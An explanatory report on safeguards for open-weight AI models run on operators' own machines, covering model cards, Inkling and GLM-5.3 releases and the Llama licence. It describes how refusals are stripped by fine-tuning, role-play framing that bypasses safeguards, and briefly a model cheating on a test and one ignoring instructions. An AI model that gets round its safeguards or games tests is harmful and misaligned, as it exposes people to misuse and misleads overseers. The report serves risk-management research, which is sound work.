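# Safeguards for open-weight AI models that run on the user's own machines

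## What changes when the user runs the model

A large language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers plus software that uses them to turn text into more text. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Other companies publish the weights. A model whose weights anyone can download is an *open-weight model*, whether or not its data and training code are also public. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model, the *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it on machines they control, and the *user* is whoever sends it requests. On a laptop, the operator and the user are often the same person.

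Most of the reasons for wanting such a model are innocent. Morgan (2026) reports in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* that businesses ask where their data goes, who can see it and how long it is kept. A company that runs the model itself need not send its data anywhere. Morgan has a commercial interest in open models, and his figures come from his own clients. One of them, a financial technology firm, had spent 60% of its annual budget three months into a contract for a closed model, and saved 30% on usage costs once it moved most engineering work to open ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found large price differences. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight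 model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Operators also keep a copy that no supplier can alter or retire, and researchers who study a model's internals often need the weights.

Users who choose an open-weight model over a closed one now give up a modest amount of capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in hacking. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate in October.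 AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later reported that Kimi did about as well as a closed model from June on three simulated networks.

These figures overstate the capability of models that a person can run on a laptop. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even at four bits per parameter, the weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes. Laptops run models at least a hundred times smaller, which are further behind.

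The program that loads the weights, receives requests and returns the output is an *inference server*. Three of them matter here:

- **vLLM** is for organisations with data-centre graphics processors and many simultaneous users. It groups their requests so that the expensive hardware stays busy.
- **llama.cpp** is for ordinary computers. It runs *quantised* models, in which each weight takes fewer bits, so that a model of eight billion parameters shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over four.
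- **Ollama** is for people who want none of the fuss. One command fetches a model with its settings and makes it ready for use on the same machine. Morgan, its chief executive, puts its users at about 10 million developers a month.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a model for working code that exploits a known flaw in a brand of office router. The same request could come from a security tester who wants to convince a client to replace the router, or from a thief.

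When a closed model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can apply safeguards at every stage of a request. Users need an account, so the developer can check who they are before giving them access. A classifier can read each request and block it. The model may also decline, because the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. While the model computes its answer, the developer can inspect its *activations*, the numbers it produces internally, and another filter can check the answer before it is sent. The developer can also keep a log, which can reveal patterns that a single request would not, such as forty questions about forty products from one account, and can then close the account. Not every provider does all of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists customer checks, monitoring for misuse and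 enforcement of usage policies among the measures that are possible when the developer controls the interface.

The developer can also change or withdraw the model for everybody. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Park, *Claude Fable 5 Is Back After US Lifts Export Controls*, 2026). Anyone who had built a product on it lost access for almost three weeks, which is a fair argument for running one's own model.

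If the same person instead downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing model files, and runs it with Ollama, the request about the router goes from one program to another on the same machine. Hugging Face records the download but receives no information about how the model is used. The only accounts, filters and logs are those the operator sets up or keeps.

One of the developer's safeguards, safety training, remains when the user runs the model. It is stored in the weights, so the model may still refuse some requests. However, AISI reported that safeguards barely impeded its hacking tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, and the testers just asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on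 capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

| Control point | Closed model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model on the operator's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may send requests | Developer | Operator |
| Reading and blocking a request | Developer | Operator, with a filter |
| Refusal by the model itself | Developer trains it and can retrain it | Comes with the weights; the operator can remove it |
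| Inspecting activations | Developer | Operator, with suitable software |
| Reading and blocking an answer | Developer | Operator, with a filter |
| Keeping a log | Developer | Operator |
| Spotting a pattern across all users of the model | Developer | Nobody |
| Banning a person from the model altogether | Developer | Nobody |
| Correcting or withdrawing every copy | Developer | Nobody |

The developer loses all of these points, but most of them pass to the operator. A bank that runs a model for its staff can screen, log and ban much as OpenAI can. When someone runs a model on their own laptop, the transfer has little practical effect, because they can remove any filter they install. The points in the last three rows are lost in every case, because each requires someone who can reach all the copies.

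Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them for paying customers, rather than running the models themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one such host, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's own programming interface at the end of March. The host is the operator, so it can refuse requests, log use and ban customers. But a banned customer can take the same weights to a competitor or run them on rented hardware.

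Developers have their own reasons to let outside hosts run their models. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations serve the model on their own computers. Moonshot released a later model, K3.1 Pro, on its own interface on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot could have monitored every user and withdrawn the model during the twelve days before publication, but since then it has been able to do so only for its own customers.

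Governments have some control over open-weight models that people get through a hosting or cloud company. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on a dangerous open-weight model would work reasonably well, since most people would need Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon to access it, and both are subject to US law. The article acknowledges that facilities abroad are a different problem. Its argument is strongest for models of Kimi's size, which few people can run at home, and weakest for a four-gigabyte file already on someone's laptop.

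### What publication makes permanent

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI found a fault in it like the one in GPT-4o, it could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it could not force them to, and the old copies would still work.

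The developer also cannot count on the safety training staying in place. To teach refusal, a developer typically shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until the model refuses by itself. Anyone who has the weights can reverse this by training the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, have consistently undone the best current methods. Defences built to resist such tampering have held for several hundred steps at most when people other than their inventors attacked them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the safety-trained model produced the training examples on request, so the attacker does not have to write them.

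Further training on harmless, commonly used data has also weakened refusals in models whose owners did not intend this. Evaluators can find out how easily a model's refusals weaken by doing further training themselves before release, as in a test of the model Inkling.

Retraining a model to provide dangerous information is much harder if the model never learned that information. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper described a study he had worked on in which researchers removed texts about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model withstood harmful retraining about ten times better than models with earlier defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues point out that a model ignorant of pathogens can still answer questions about them if the user pastes in the relevant textbook chapter. It is also unclear whether the method can work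 for hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

### Three situations

Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on who controls the machine and what they want.

The **careless operator** means no harm and accepts the software's defaults. A small firm might install Ollama on a rented server and leave it open to the internet, as thousands of operators have done, or retrain a model on its customer correspondence without realizing that the model now refuses fewer requests. A safeguard helps this firm if it works without the firm having to do anything.

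The **honest operator with a misbehaving user** is in a stronger position. Say a university runs vLLM for five thousand students, and one of them wants the router exploit to use against the examinations office. The university controls the server, so the student cannot switch off the filter or delete the log. This case is the most like a hosted service, and most of a hosted service's methods work here if the university sets them up.

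The **operator who wants the misuse** controls everything, so he can simply leave a filter off. He does not need to know how to retrain a model, because others have done it for him. Casper found some 7,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "uncensored" and "abliterated", labels for models whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards. Tse and colleagues group the people who might exploit a model by their means, from ordinary users with ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors as well equipped as a model developer. They add that capabilities can pass from one group to another. Once a professional team strips a model's safeguards and republishes it, any ordinary user can get it. The operator is still limited by hardware, at least for the largest models, and by whatever dangerous knowledge the weights lack.

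The situations can overlap. If the small firm leaves its server open, any stranger who finds it can misuse the model without the firm knowing it has any users.

### Safeguards that an operator cannot simply switch off

Casper and colleagues have in effect designed their survey of technical safeguards around the operator who wants the misuse. They admit a method only if it applies to open-weight releases and nobody can trivially disable it. Five groups of methods qualify, in the order of a model's life:

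1. *Training data curation* keeps dangerous material out of what the model learns.
2. *Tamper-resistant training and unlearning* try to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights, or to erase knowledge that the model already has.
3. *Tampering evaluations* measure what the model can do after someone has attacked its safeguards.
4. *Staged deployment* gives limited access before full release, while the developer can still change its mind.
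5. *Provenance and forensics* help to establish which model a file contains, where it came from and what others have done to it.

Developers had reported little of this by late 2025. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for ten of the most-downloaded families of language models released that year. Six families' documents mentioned curating data for safety, and one family's, gpt-oss, mentioned an evaluation under tampering. None mentioned any of the other three, though developers may have taken steps they did not document. Staged deployment has since had a prominent trial. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai first gave its model GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues,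 three of whom work there.

The five groups leave out filters, usage policies, customer checks and documentation. Leaving them out makes sense when the operator wants the misuse, since he can turn off a filter and ignore a document. But the university does not want to turn its filter off, and the small firm might have kept its model's refusals intact if it had read a warning about retraining before it started.

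## Model cards and the release of Inkling

A warning about retraining belongs in the *model card*, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its origin, uses, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the format in 2019. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down the error rates by age and sex. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) lists the nine parts of the original design: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which results may differ), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

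Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which adopted the format. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes today's card as a text file with a machine-readable header. The header lists items such as the licence in a fixed form so that the site can sort models by them. The developer can write as much or as little as it likes below the header, and sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional.

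Before putting a model on its vLLM server, the university with five thousand students would want to learn from the model card who trained the model and whether other models' answers went into the training. It would also want tests that resemble its own use and a frank account of how the model fails. It would need advice on what to install around the model, because the developer will not be there to do it.

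### What Thinking Machines published with Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company run by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model accepts text, images and audio and produces text. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits almost any use. The full-precision weights need two terabytes of graphics memory, or eight NVIDIA B300 processors, and a quantised version needs 600 gigabytes, or four B300s. The card's readers are therefore mostly companies, universities and hosting firms rather than people with laptops.

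Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, wrote that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and that the separate document on training data held almost nothing of interest. The account of the model's origin is especially thin. Thinking Machines lists public data, third-party data and data that it describes only as "synthetically generated or augmented". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reported that in the final phase of training the company used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An operator could not learn this from the card. In Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), the entry for "Model dependencies" is "N/A". That may be correct in a narrow sense, since the company trained Inkling from scratch. But a model trained on another model's answers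 can pick up its refusals and blind spots.

The card is more useful on tests. It has scores for FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests touching on national security and public safety together with harmless look-alikes, and for StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse. Here are five of the nine models that Thinking Machines compared:

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
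|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

Thinking Machines does not explain in the card what the percentages count. They make sense if the adversarial column is the share of harmful requests the model handled safely and the benign column is the share of harmless requests it answered. On that reading, Inkling did best of the six open-weight models on harmful requests and rarely refused a harmless one. Claude Fable 5 handled more of the harmful requests safely than Inkling did, but it answered barely more than half of the harmless ones.

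StrongREJECT is little help in choosing a model because all nine scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Inkling on StrongREJECT but got less than half of Inkling's score on FORTRESS. FORTRESS is also only a rough guide, since GLM-5.2 scored 71.3% on it but refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI set. If the university is worried about hacking, it should test models with its own hacking requests.

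Thinking Machines admits to one known failure: Inkling occasionally complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play. A student who is refused the router exploit when asking directly might get it by requesting a scene in which a character types out the code. The card has no figure for how often this works.

The company advises operators not to rely on refusals alone and to add a guard model, a second model that checks requests and answers against a safety policy. It names Llama Guard as one that works with Inkling. It also recommends rate limits, monitoring, and tests on the operator's own population and languages. This advice is concrete enough for the university to act on.

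Thinking Machines tells operators not to use the model for medical, legal or safety-critical decisions unless they first fine-tune it further, validate it for the field and have people check it. The card doesn't mention that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. An operator who fine-tuned the model but skimped on the other steps could end up with a less safe model than the one it downloaded.

### Testing Inkling with the refusals removed

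Thinking Machines made its fuller case for releasing the weights in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a blog post published on 31 July. The weights had already been public for sixteen days, so outsiders could no longer influence the decision.

The company's own staff tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on three kinds of material. They checked what the models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about hacking, and whether the models could put that knowledge to use. They tried a broad range of harmful requests, including some where the model worked as an agent with tools. And they ran harmful prompts paired with innocent look-alikes in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. Four outside organisations had early access as well:

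- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could tell a test from real use.

Thinking Machines reports that none of the four outside testers found that Inkling's abilities would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where they compared safeguards, that Inkling's were meaningfully weaker. Each tester had its own area, and only FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking, where a mistaken release would do the most damage. Only one outside check therefore supports the conclusion about those abilities, and the public has only the company's summary of that check.

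All of these tests have a weakness when a model's weights will be published. If the model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered, but an attacker can find out by removing the refusals. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, ran them on its weapons and hacking tests, and compared the results with those of existing open-weight models. OpenAI had done a similar study for its own open-weight models in 2025. Thinking Machines found that the compliant variants did no better than models anyone can already download, so an attacker would gain little by removing Inkling's refusals. It concluded that the release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models.

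This is easy to believe for hacking, since Inkling is worse at programming than GLM-5.2. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But the conclusion depends on the company's choice of comparison. GLM-5.2 had come out a month earlier, and in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. AISI found it about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. A new release does not have to be very safe to add no risk beyond that of a model with those skills and so few refusals. Inkling might have failed the same comparison against the open-weight models available a year earlier.

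The baseline also rises with every release. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive models even when each looks acceptable on its own. If each new model were 3% more useful to an attacker than the one before, every developer could honestly report no material added risk, but after ten releases the latest model would be about a third more useful than the original baseline.

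Thinking Machines trained its variants to comply, but a well-funded attacker could also train for skill. Such training can improve a model substantially. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, including a rise from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on real software flaws. Thinking Machines did not publish its compliant variants' scores or how much it trained them, so other researchers cannot judge how close it came to the worst case.

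### Holding back the weights of GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines wants to open access to more capable models in stages. A model might start with a small group of users on the developer's servers, then move to monitored public use, and finally become available for download if the evidence supports it. The company would add a stage between hosted access and download, in which customers could fine-tune the model through a service while the provider keeps the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in that stage. It has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it from advancing.

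When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It published them after eleven days, on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai delayed the weights because of the model's hacking skill, which, according to the model card, had developed faster than the company expected. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had rewarded the model in training for finding software flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew beyond what the company had aimed for.

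Concordia AI and Z.ai later wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues together, and they use GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release. The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others have stripped the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and collects reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, admits only vetted researchers or approved users, or hosts the model while it evaluates a release of the weights |
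| Red | Crosses a red line, for example in biological or hacking risk | Suspends the release; if the weights are already public, relies on defences elsewhere in society |

The developer places a model by weighing where it will run, who might misuse it, what a capable attacker could get out of it, and how much harm society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement rather than a formula, and accept that different organisations will judge the same model differently. But they insist that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all.

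Thinking Machines did not use these zones, but it in effect argued for green, because it tested the stripped variants and found the risk acceptable. GLM-5.3 is harder to place. During the delay, Z.ai treated it like a yellow model, with vetted partners and controlled access. Publishing the weights ended those controls, as Z.ai acknowledged at the time. Under the framework, the model should have been green by then, meaning safe enough even without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues do not assign it a zone.

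Outside researchers published their findings after the release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. In late October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported on tests by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. If these findings had come during the delay, Z.ai could have withheld the weights for longer.

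The delay probably did some good. According to Axios, Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The delay gave developers eleven days to work on patches, though that is a short time to patch so much software.

GLM-5.3's model card gives operators very little help with running the model safely. In early September it consisted of benchmark scores, notes on serving the model and long footnotes on how Z.ai had run the benchmarks. Z.ai presented the hacking scores as achievements. The card included no safety results, list of known failures or advice on safeguards. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. The model's release process was more cautious than Inkling's, but an operator who wanted to run a model safely would have learned more from Inkling's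 card.

### What 500 model cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these models, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85%) stated a licence, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific content in their documentation. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses that the developer forbids. Chae and colleagues doubt that many of these policies would be legally enforceable.

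The most popular models do not have the best documentation, even though more people would notice gaps in it. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a model card contained. The developer's identity mattered far more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many such words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Each developer seems to write cards according to its own habits, and neither praise nor complaints from users appear to have changed those habits much.

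These figures measure the presence of words, not the quality of the information. Chae and colleagues searched for terms from a US government list of risks. Some of the terms are very broad. Any form of "capability" counts towards chemical, biological and nuclear risk, "environment" towards environmental impact, and "interaction" towards risks from how people deal with AI.

GLM-5.3 came out too late for the audit, but its card shows how such an audit can go wrong. The card includes the terms "cyber capability", the "interaction rounds" between an agent and its "environment", and "unauthorized" downloads by a model that tries to cheat on a test. Those terms would be enough to count the card under five of the twelve risk categories, including data privacy, even though it reports no safety results.

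Gao and colleagues measured this kind of error in a keyword filter they had built to find model documents that discuss ethics. They read a sample of 243 Hugging Face cards that the filter had selected and found that 88 (36.2%) were irrelevant. The word "private" often referred to an unreleased dataset, and "disclaimer" to a notice that Hugging Face's staff had written the card. The researchers then dropped both words and analysed 265 documents by hand. Most of the text described problems. Advice on addressing them was scarce and seldom gave developers specific steps to take. Many projects had copied their ethics paragraphs word for word from others.

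So 75.2% is best read as an upper limit on the share of popular models with useful safety information, and the true share is probably much lower. Chae and colleagues reached a similar view from reading the cards. Safety sections often contain only a general disclaimer that the model may produce harmful content, with no information on who tested it, how, or under what pressure it failed. Chae and colleagues also object to what they call the hidden heritage problem, where developers do not disclose that other models' answers shaped their own models. Inkling's card has both faults in a mild form, since it reports a failure without giving the rate and mentions synthetic data without naming the source.

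### A safety card that an operator could use

Chae and colleagues propose a separate *safety card* for open-weight models. The developer first describes the model and its intended uses, and ticks the assumptions behind the release, such as that others will fine-tune the model and that nobody will monitor it. The developer then lists the model's heritage: the base model, any model that supplied training data, and any model that judged answers during safety training. The card also reports the model's behavior in five situations: a direct harmful request, a paraphrased one, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and jailbreaks (prompts crafted to defeat refusals). For each situation, the developer gives the number of prompts, the test date, and whether a person or a model judged the answers. Benchmark scores are optional. The developer also estimates how much effort it takes to remove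 the safeguards and lists what has not been tested. The card ends with a notice that the results apply only to this release and that anyone who publishes a modified version must test it again.

The emphasis on observed behaviour is right, but it is less clear that a model's heritage should take priority over test results, as Chae and colleagues argue. If role-play gets past the model's safeguards one time in five, the university can act on that immediately, but it can do much less with the name of the model that graded the training answers.

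The template is also long, with well over a hundred boxes and blanks. To the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone, Chae and colleagues reply that people who deploy models have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. That is fair for the university, but a small firm that installed Ollama with one command is much closer to a consumer who doesn't read privacy notices. No template stops a developer from describing its own model too favorably, so Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform.

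Some of the entries could help people who want to misuse the model. For example, the template has a blank for the most effective way to bypass the safeguards. An operator would gain little from this, because he has the weights and can retrain them, but a student at the university, who has only the chat window, might find it very useful. Developers could publish the type of attack and its success rate and leave out the prompts.

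An operator could fill in the most useful rows for Inkling as follows, with facts from Thinking Machines and Axios and an action for each:

| Item | What is known about Inkling | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Released 15 July 2026, in full precision and quantised; the card does not specify which one the safety scores belong to | Note which version is running and test that one |
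| Heritage | Trained from scratch; late training used answers from Kimi K2.5 and other open models, share unknown | Test refusals on the topics that matter locally |
| Direct harmful requests | 98.6% on StrongREJECT | Expect refusals to stop casual misuse only |
| Adversarial requests | 78.0% on FORTRESS | Put a guard model on both requests and answers |
| Role-play and indirect requests | Sometimes complies; rate not published | Try 50 such prompts before opening the service |
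| Escalation over a long conversation | Outside testers tried it; results not published | Have the guard model read the whole conversation, and limit the request rate |
| After fine-tuning | Refusals can be removed; effort not published | Repeat all these tests after every change to the weights |
| Unsuitable uses | Medical, legal and safety-critical decisions without validation and human review | Block these uses or assign a qualified reviewer |

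If the model complies with none of the suggested 50 prompts, the university can be about 95% confident that the true compliance rate for prompts of that kind is below 6%. With five thousand students, a 6% rate would still be far too high to do without a guard model. If the model complies with ten, the university will know before the test ends that it needs a guard model.

### Whether operators read model cards

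A model card protects people only if the operator reads it and acts on it. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Chae and colleagues observed operators doing either. Chae and colleagues leave open whether better documentation reduces misuse. They suggest tracking misuse rates over time for models with good and bad documentation, and running controlled experiments with people who build on models, but they acknowledge that cause and effect would be hard to establish.

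The missing link between downloads and documentation suggests that people do not choose models for their cards, but this is weak evidence because automated systems account for some downloads and an operator may read the card only after choosing. Gao and colleagues cite interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, in which documentation emerged as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into use, so at least some operators feel the lack of it. Distributors can also pass on a card's advice. NVIDIA repeats Thinking Machines' recommendations on its own page for Inkling, including content filters, rate limits and monitoring, and links to the full card. More operators will see the advice as a result, but the page does not show whether any of them installed a filter.

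Better evidence will be hard to get because outsiders cannot see how operators use a model on their own machines, which also makes the safeguards hard to enforce. Hugging Face could show a short safety card to half of the people who download a model and none to the rest, but it could not compare what the two groups did next. Researchers would have to recruit operators who agreed to be observed. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to count on cards to change what careless operators do. For a small firm that accepts whatever the software installs, a guard model that came with the download and ran by default would probably do more than the best-written advice to add one.

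## The Llama licence and the enforcement of use restrictions

Operators are not legally obliged to follow a model card. Thinking Machines tells operators not to use Inkling for medical decisions without further validation, but the model's licence, Apache 2.0, contains no such rule, so a clinic that ignores the advice breaks no agreement. To forbid a use, a developer needs a legally binding document. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes the usual method, in which the developer writes an acceptable use policy and makes it binding by including it in the model's licence or in the terms of service. An operator who downloads the weights uses no service, so the policy binds them only if the licence includes it.

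### What Meta grants and what it forbids

Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets almost anyone use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. A start-up that passes 700 million users later does not need one. This clause keeps the model from Meta's biggest rivals and has little to do with misuse.

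Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the agreement and a short copyright notice, and must display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on a website or in the product's documentation. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a mention on the last page of a four-page article is not prominent enough. An organisation that trains a new model on Llama's answers and distributes it must start the new model's name with "Llama", even if the new model contains none of Llama's weights. The earlier licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were stricter and did not allow anyone to use the answers to improve models outside the Llama family.

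Everyone who accepts the licence also agrees to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Much of the policy bans things that are already crimes, such as terrorism and fraud, but it also restricts uses that are legal in most places. Operators may not use Llama 4 for military purposes or espionage, to operate critical infrastructure, or to pass off its output as written by a person. Meta's example of critical infrastructure is an electric company that wants Llama's help managing the city of Burlington's grid. The company may not use Llama for that, but it could use it for work unrelated to operating the grid. Operators must also tell their own users about any known dangers of their system.

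Two of Meta's prohibitions are relevant to the request for a router exploit. Meta forbids the creation of malicious code and makes no exception for security testing, so on a literal reading the tester who wants to convince a client breaks the policy, as the thief does. The tester could ask for permission, since Meta considers exceptions case by case. Meta also forbids using the model in any action to remove safety measures. That appears to cover anyone who strips out Llama 4's refusals, including a researcher who only wants to know how easily they can be removed.

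The operator also promises not to "allow others to use" the model for these purposes. A university that serves Llama 4 to five thousand students therefore has to worry about how they use it. It is arguable whether a university "allowed" a misuse that it tried to prevent, but one that had installed a filter would have a stronger case. Meta grants companies based in the European Union and individuals who live there no rights in its multimodal models, which include both Llama 4 models. A Dutch firm therefore has no licence to run Llama 4, although its staff may use a product that an American company has built on it.

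If an operator breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the operator must then delete the model and stop using it. The licence ends automatically only if a licensee sues someone on the grounds that Llama infringes the licensee's intellectual property. To end it for misuse, Meta has to learn of the misuse and decide to act. The licence gives Meta no right to inspect an operator's machines and sets no fixed penalty. Meta confirms that it cannot see what anyone types into a downloaded model, and it relies on people to report violations by email.

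### Llama in Chinese military research

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the main research institution of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military use. They had described the system, ChatBIT, in a paper that June, and intended it to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta answered that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army violated its acceptable use policy, and played down the importance of a single outdated model. Within days it announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so Meta lifts its ban on military use for users it chooses.

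Meta could have done little more than object. It could have ended the researchers' licence, but it had no way to check whether they then deleted the model. It could also have sued. The Llama 4 licence sends disputes to California's courts, but their judgments would have little effect on a Chinese military institute that ignored them. Meta would also have had to prove that the researchers had agreed to its terms, and to quantify its loss from the misuse of a product it gives away. Meta could have taken these steps only if it knew about the project, and outsiders learned of it only because the researchers published a paper.

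Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, infer from the case that the technical availability of weights is more pressing than the legal restrictions on them. That is surely right for military users. But a foreign army is about the hardest party for a company to enforce a licence against, so the case shows little about whether Meta could enforce its terms against an ordinary business in California or Ohio. Enforcement there depends on what kind of legal claim Meta has.

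### Copyright in a file of numbers

A licence for ordinary software gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is unlawful, and the licence gives permission only on certain conditions. Someone who breaks a condition is therefore copying without permission, and the owner can sue even if that person never agreed to the licence. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source licences in 2008, but it applies only if the owner has a copyright.

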